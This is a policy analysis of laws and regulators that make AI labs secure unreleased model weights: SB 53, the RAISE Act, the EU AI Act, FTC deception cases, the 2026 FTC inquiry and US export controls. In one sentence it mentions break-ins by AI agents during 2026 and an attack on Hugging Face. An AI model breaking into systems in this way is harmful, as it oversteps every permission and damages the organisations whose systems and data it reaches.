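California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. New York's RAISE Act, whose final form closely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

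| Law | Security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure; the code adds a stated attacker and a five-day report of theft | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state attorney general can sue; an emergency agency receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
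| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 makes the Seoul commitments largely compulsory for the biggest labs, but it keeps their main weakness, which is that each company decides how strong its own security will be. Because the state can punish a company for doing less than it said, a lab that promises SL4 and reaches SL3 could be in more trouble than one that promises SL2 and achieves it. This gives labs a reason to promise less. The law does at least make it riskier for a company to ignore a framework it has published.

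California's duty to report incidents is much narrower than Europe's. In California, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model, the lab would probably not have to report it until someone was hurt, when a report could prevent little. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, but these deadlines apply only to incidents that must be reported.

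The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A lab with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every half hour. A lawsuit could still do expensive damage to the lab's reputation, and the state could raise the total penalty by counting several violations.

Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from 2028, which California's law does not. This could address the biggest gap in the American rules, since an attorney general who never sees inside a lab will find it hard to prove that the lab broke its framework. The history of Responsible Care suggests that how much the audits help will depend on whether auditors test a lab's defences or only check that it has written procedures.

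### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

American law can also make promises enforceable when no AI law requires them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publicly claims to do something but doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. The agency has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their decisions.

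The FTC's case against Twitter shows how a regulator can hold a company to its public claims about security. Hackers took administrative control of Twitter in 2009, in one case by guessing a weak password. Twitter had told users that it protected their information with measures designed to prevent unauthorised access, and the FTC alleged that this was deceptive. Twitter settled without a fine but agreed to have an independent auditor assess its security programme every other year for ten years. In 2022 it paid $150 million after the government accused it of breaking that settlement by using contact details collected for security to target advertisements.

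Twitter's promise was hardly more specific than the labs' promise of an "appropriately secure environment", so vague wording does not fully protect a company that neglects basic precautions. The audits that followed were more demanding than anything the labs have jointly promised for securing model weights.

The FTC would have a harder case over model weights than over users' personal data. A person choosing a chatbot may not care whether a spy can copy the model, so the FTC might struggle to show that a lab's security claim affected her decision. Business customers who entrust a lab with sensitive work might care more, especially if the same weakness exposed their data.

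On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency's inquiry into AI companies covered the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Baker Botts links the inquiry to growing pressure from federal agencies after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, although Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of October, Baker Botts expected the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents.

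Even if no case follows, the FTC can ask for internal records and compare them with the companies' claims, whereas the scorecards had to rely on what companies chose to publish. But the inquiry covers possible deception and risks to consumers in general, and it may never extend to how labs protect model weights. The inquiry does not show that any lab has deceived anyone.

### The restrictions of June 2026

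Governments can also act without waiting for a company to break a promise, as the US government did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini reported that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

In this case the security changes followed government compulsion. Anthropic had a strong reason to agree to them, since it could not sell its best models until the government was satisfied. But the public account does not specify what changed. The improvements may have been to the filters that prevent misuse, in which case the episode is weak evidence about preventing theft. Anthropic might also have made some of the changes later without being compelled.

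Other labs worked with the government before releasing models the following month. OpenAI did so before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. They may have been trying to avoid Anthropic's experience. But OpenAI had agreed to early government testing almost two years earlier, so it may simply have been continuing that arrangement.

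### Whether the law has improved disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's members earned only eight of 18 possible points for model weight security in Wang and colleagues' 2024 scorecard, when the pressure on them was purely voluntary. If compulsory disclosure works, scores on a similar assessment should be higher today.

Nobody appears to have repeated it. The nearest evidence is an index from the Future of Life Institute. In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, the institute still found too little disclosure to assess the security of model weights. This suggests the law had not quickly transformed what labs publish, but the institute did not design the index to detect smaller improvements.

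SB 53 also could make only a limited difference at first, because METR had found provisions on weight security in eleven of the twelve published frameworks by December 2025, the month before the law took effect. The law lets companies redact details to protect trade secrets and security, so a lab can comply with a fairly general description. Anthropic's risk report describes its limits on outgoing data, but the company's own policy had begun to call for such reports, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the disclosure was due to the law.

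Europe's rules could improve security without improving public disclosure, because companies send their detailed reports to the AI Office. It is too early to tell whether legal duties have made labs more open about weight security. The EU has been able to fine companies only since August 2026, New York's law is not yet in force, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away.

A fair test in 2027 would apply the three indicators from 2024 to the same companies again. It should include some companies that the laws do not cover, just as the studies of Responsible Care included non-members. Otherwise, a general trend towards openness could look like an effect of the law.
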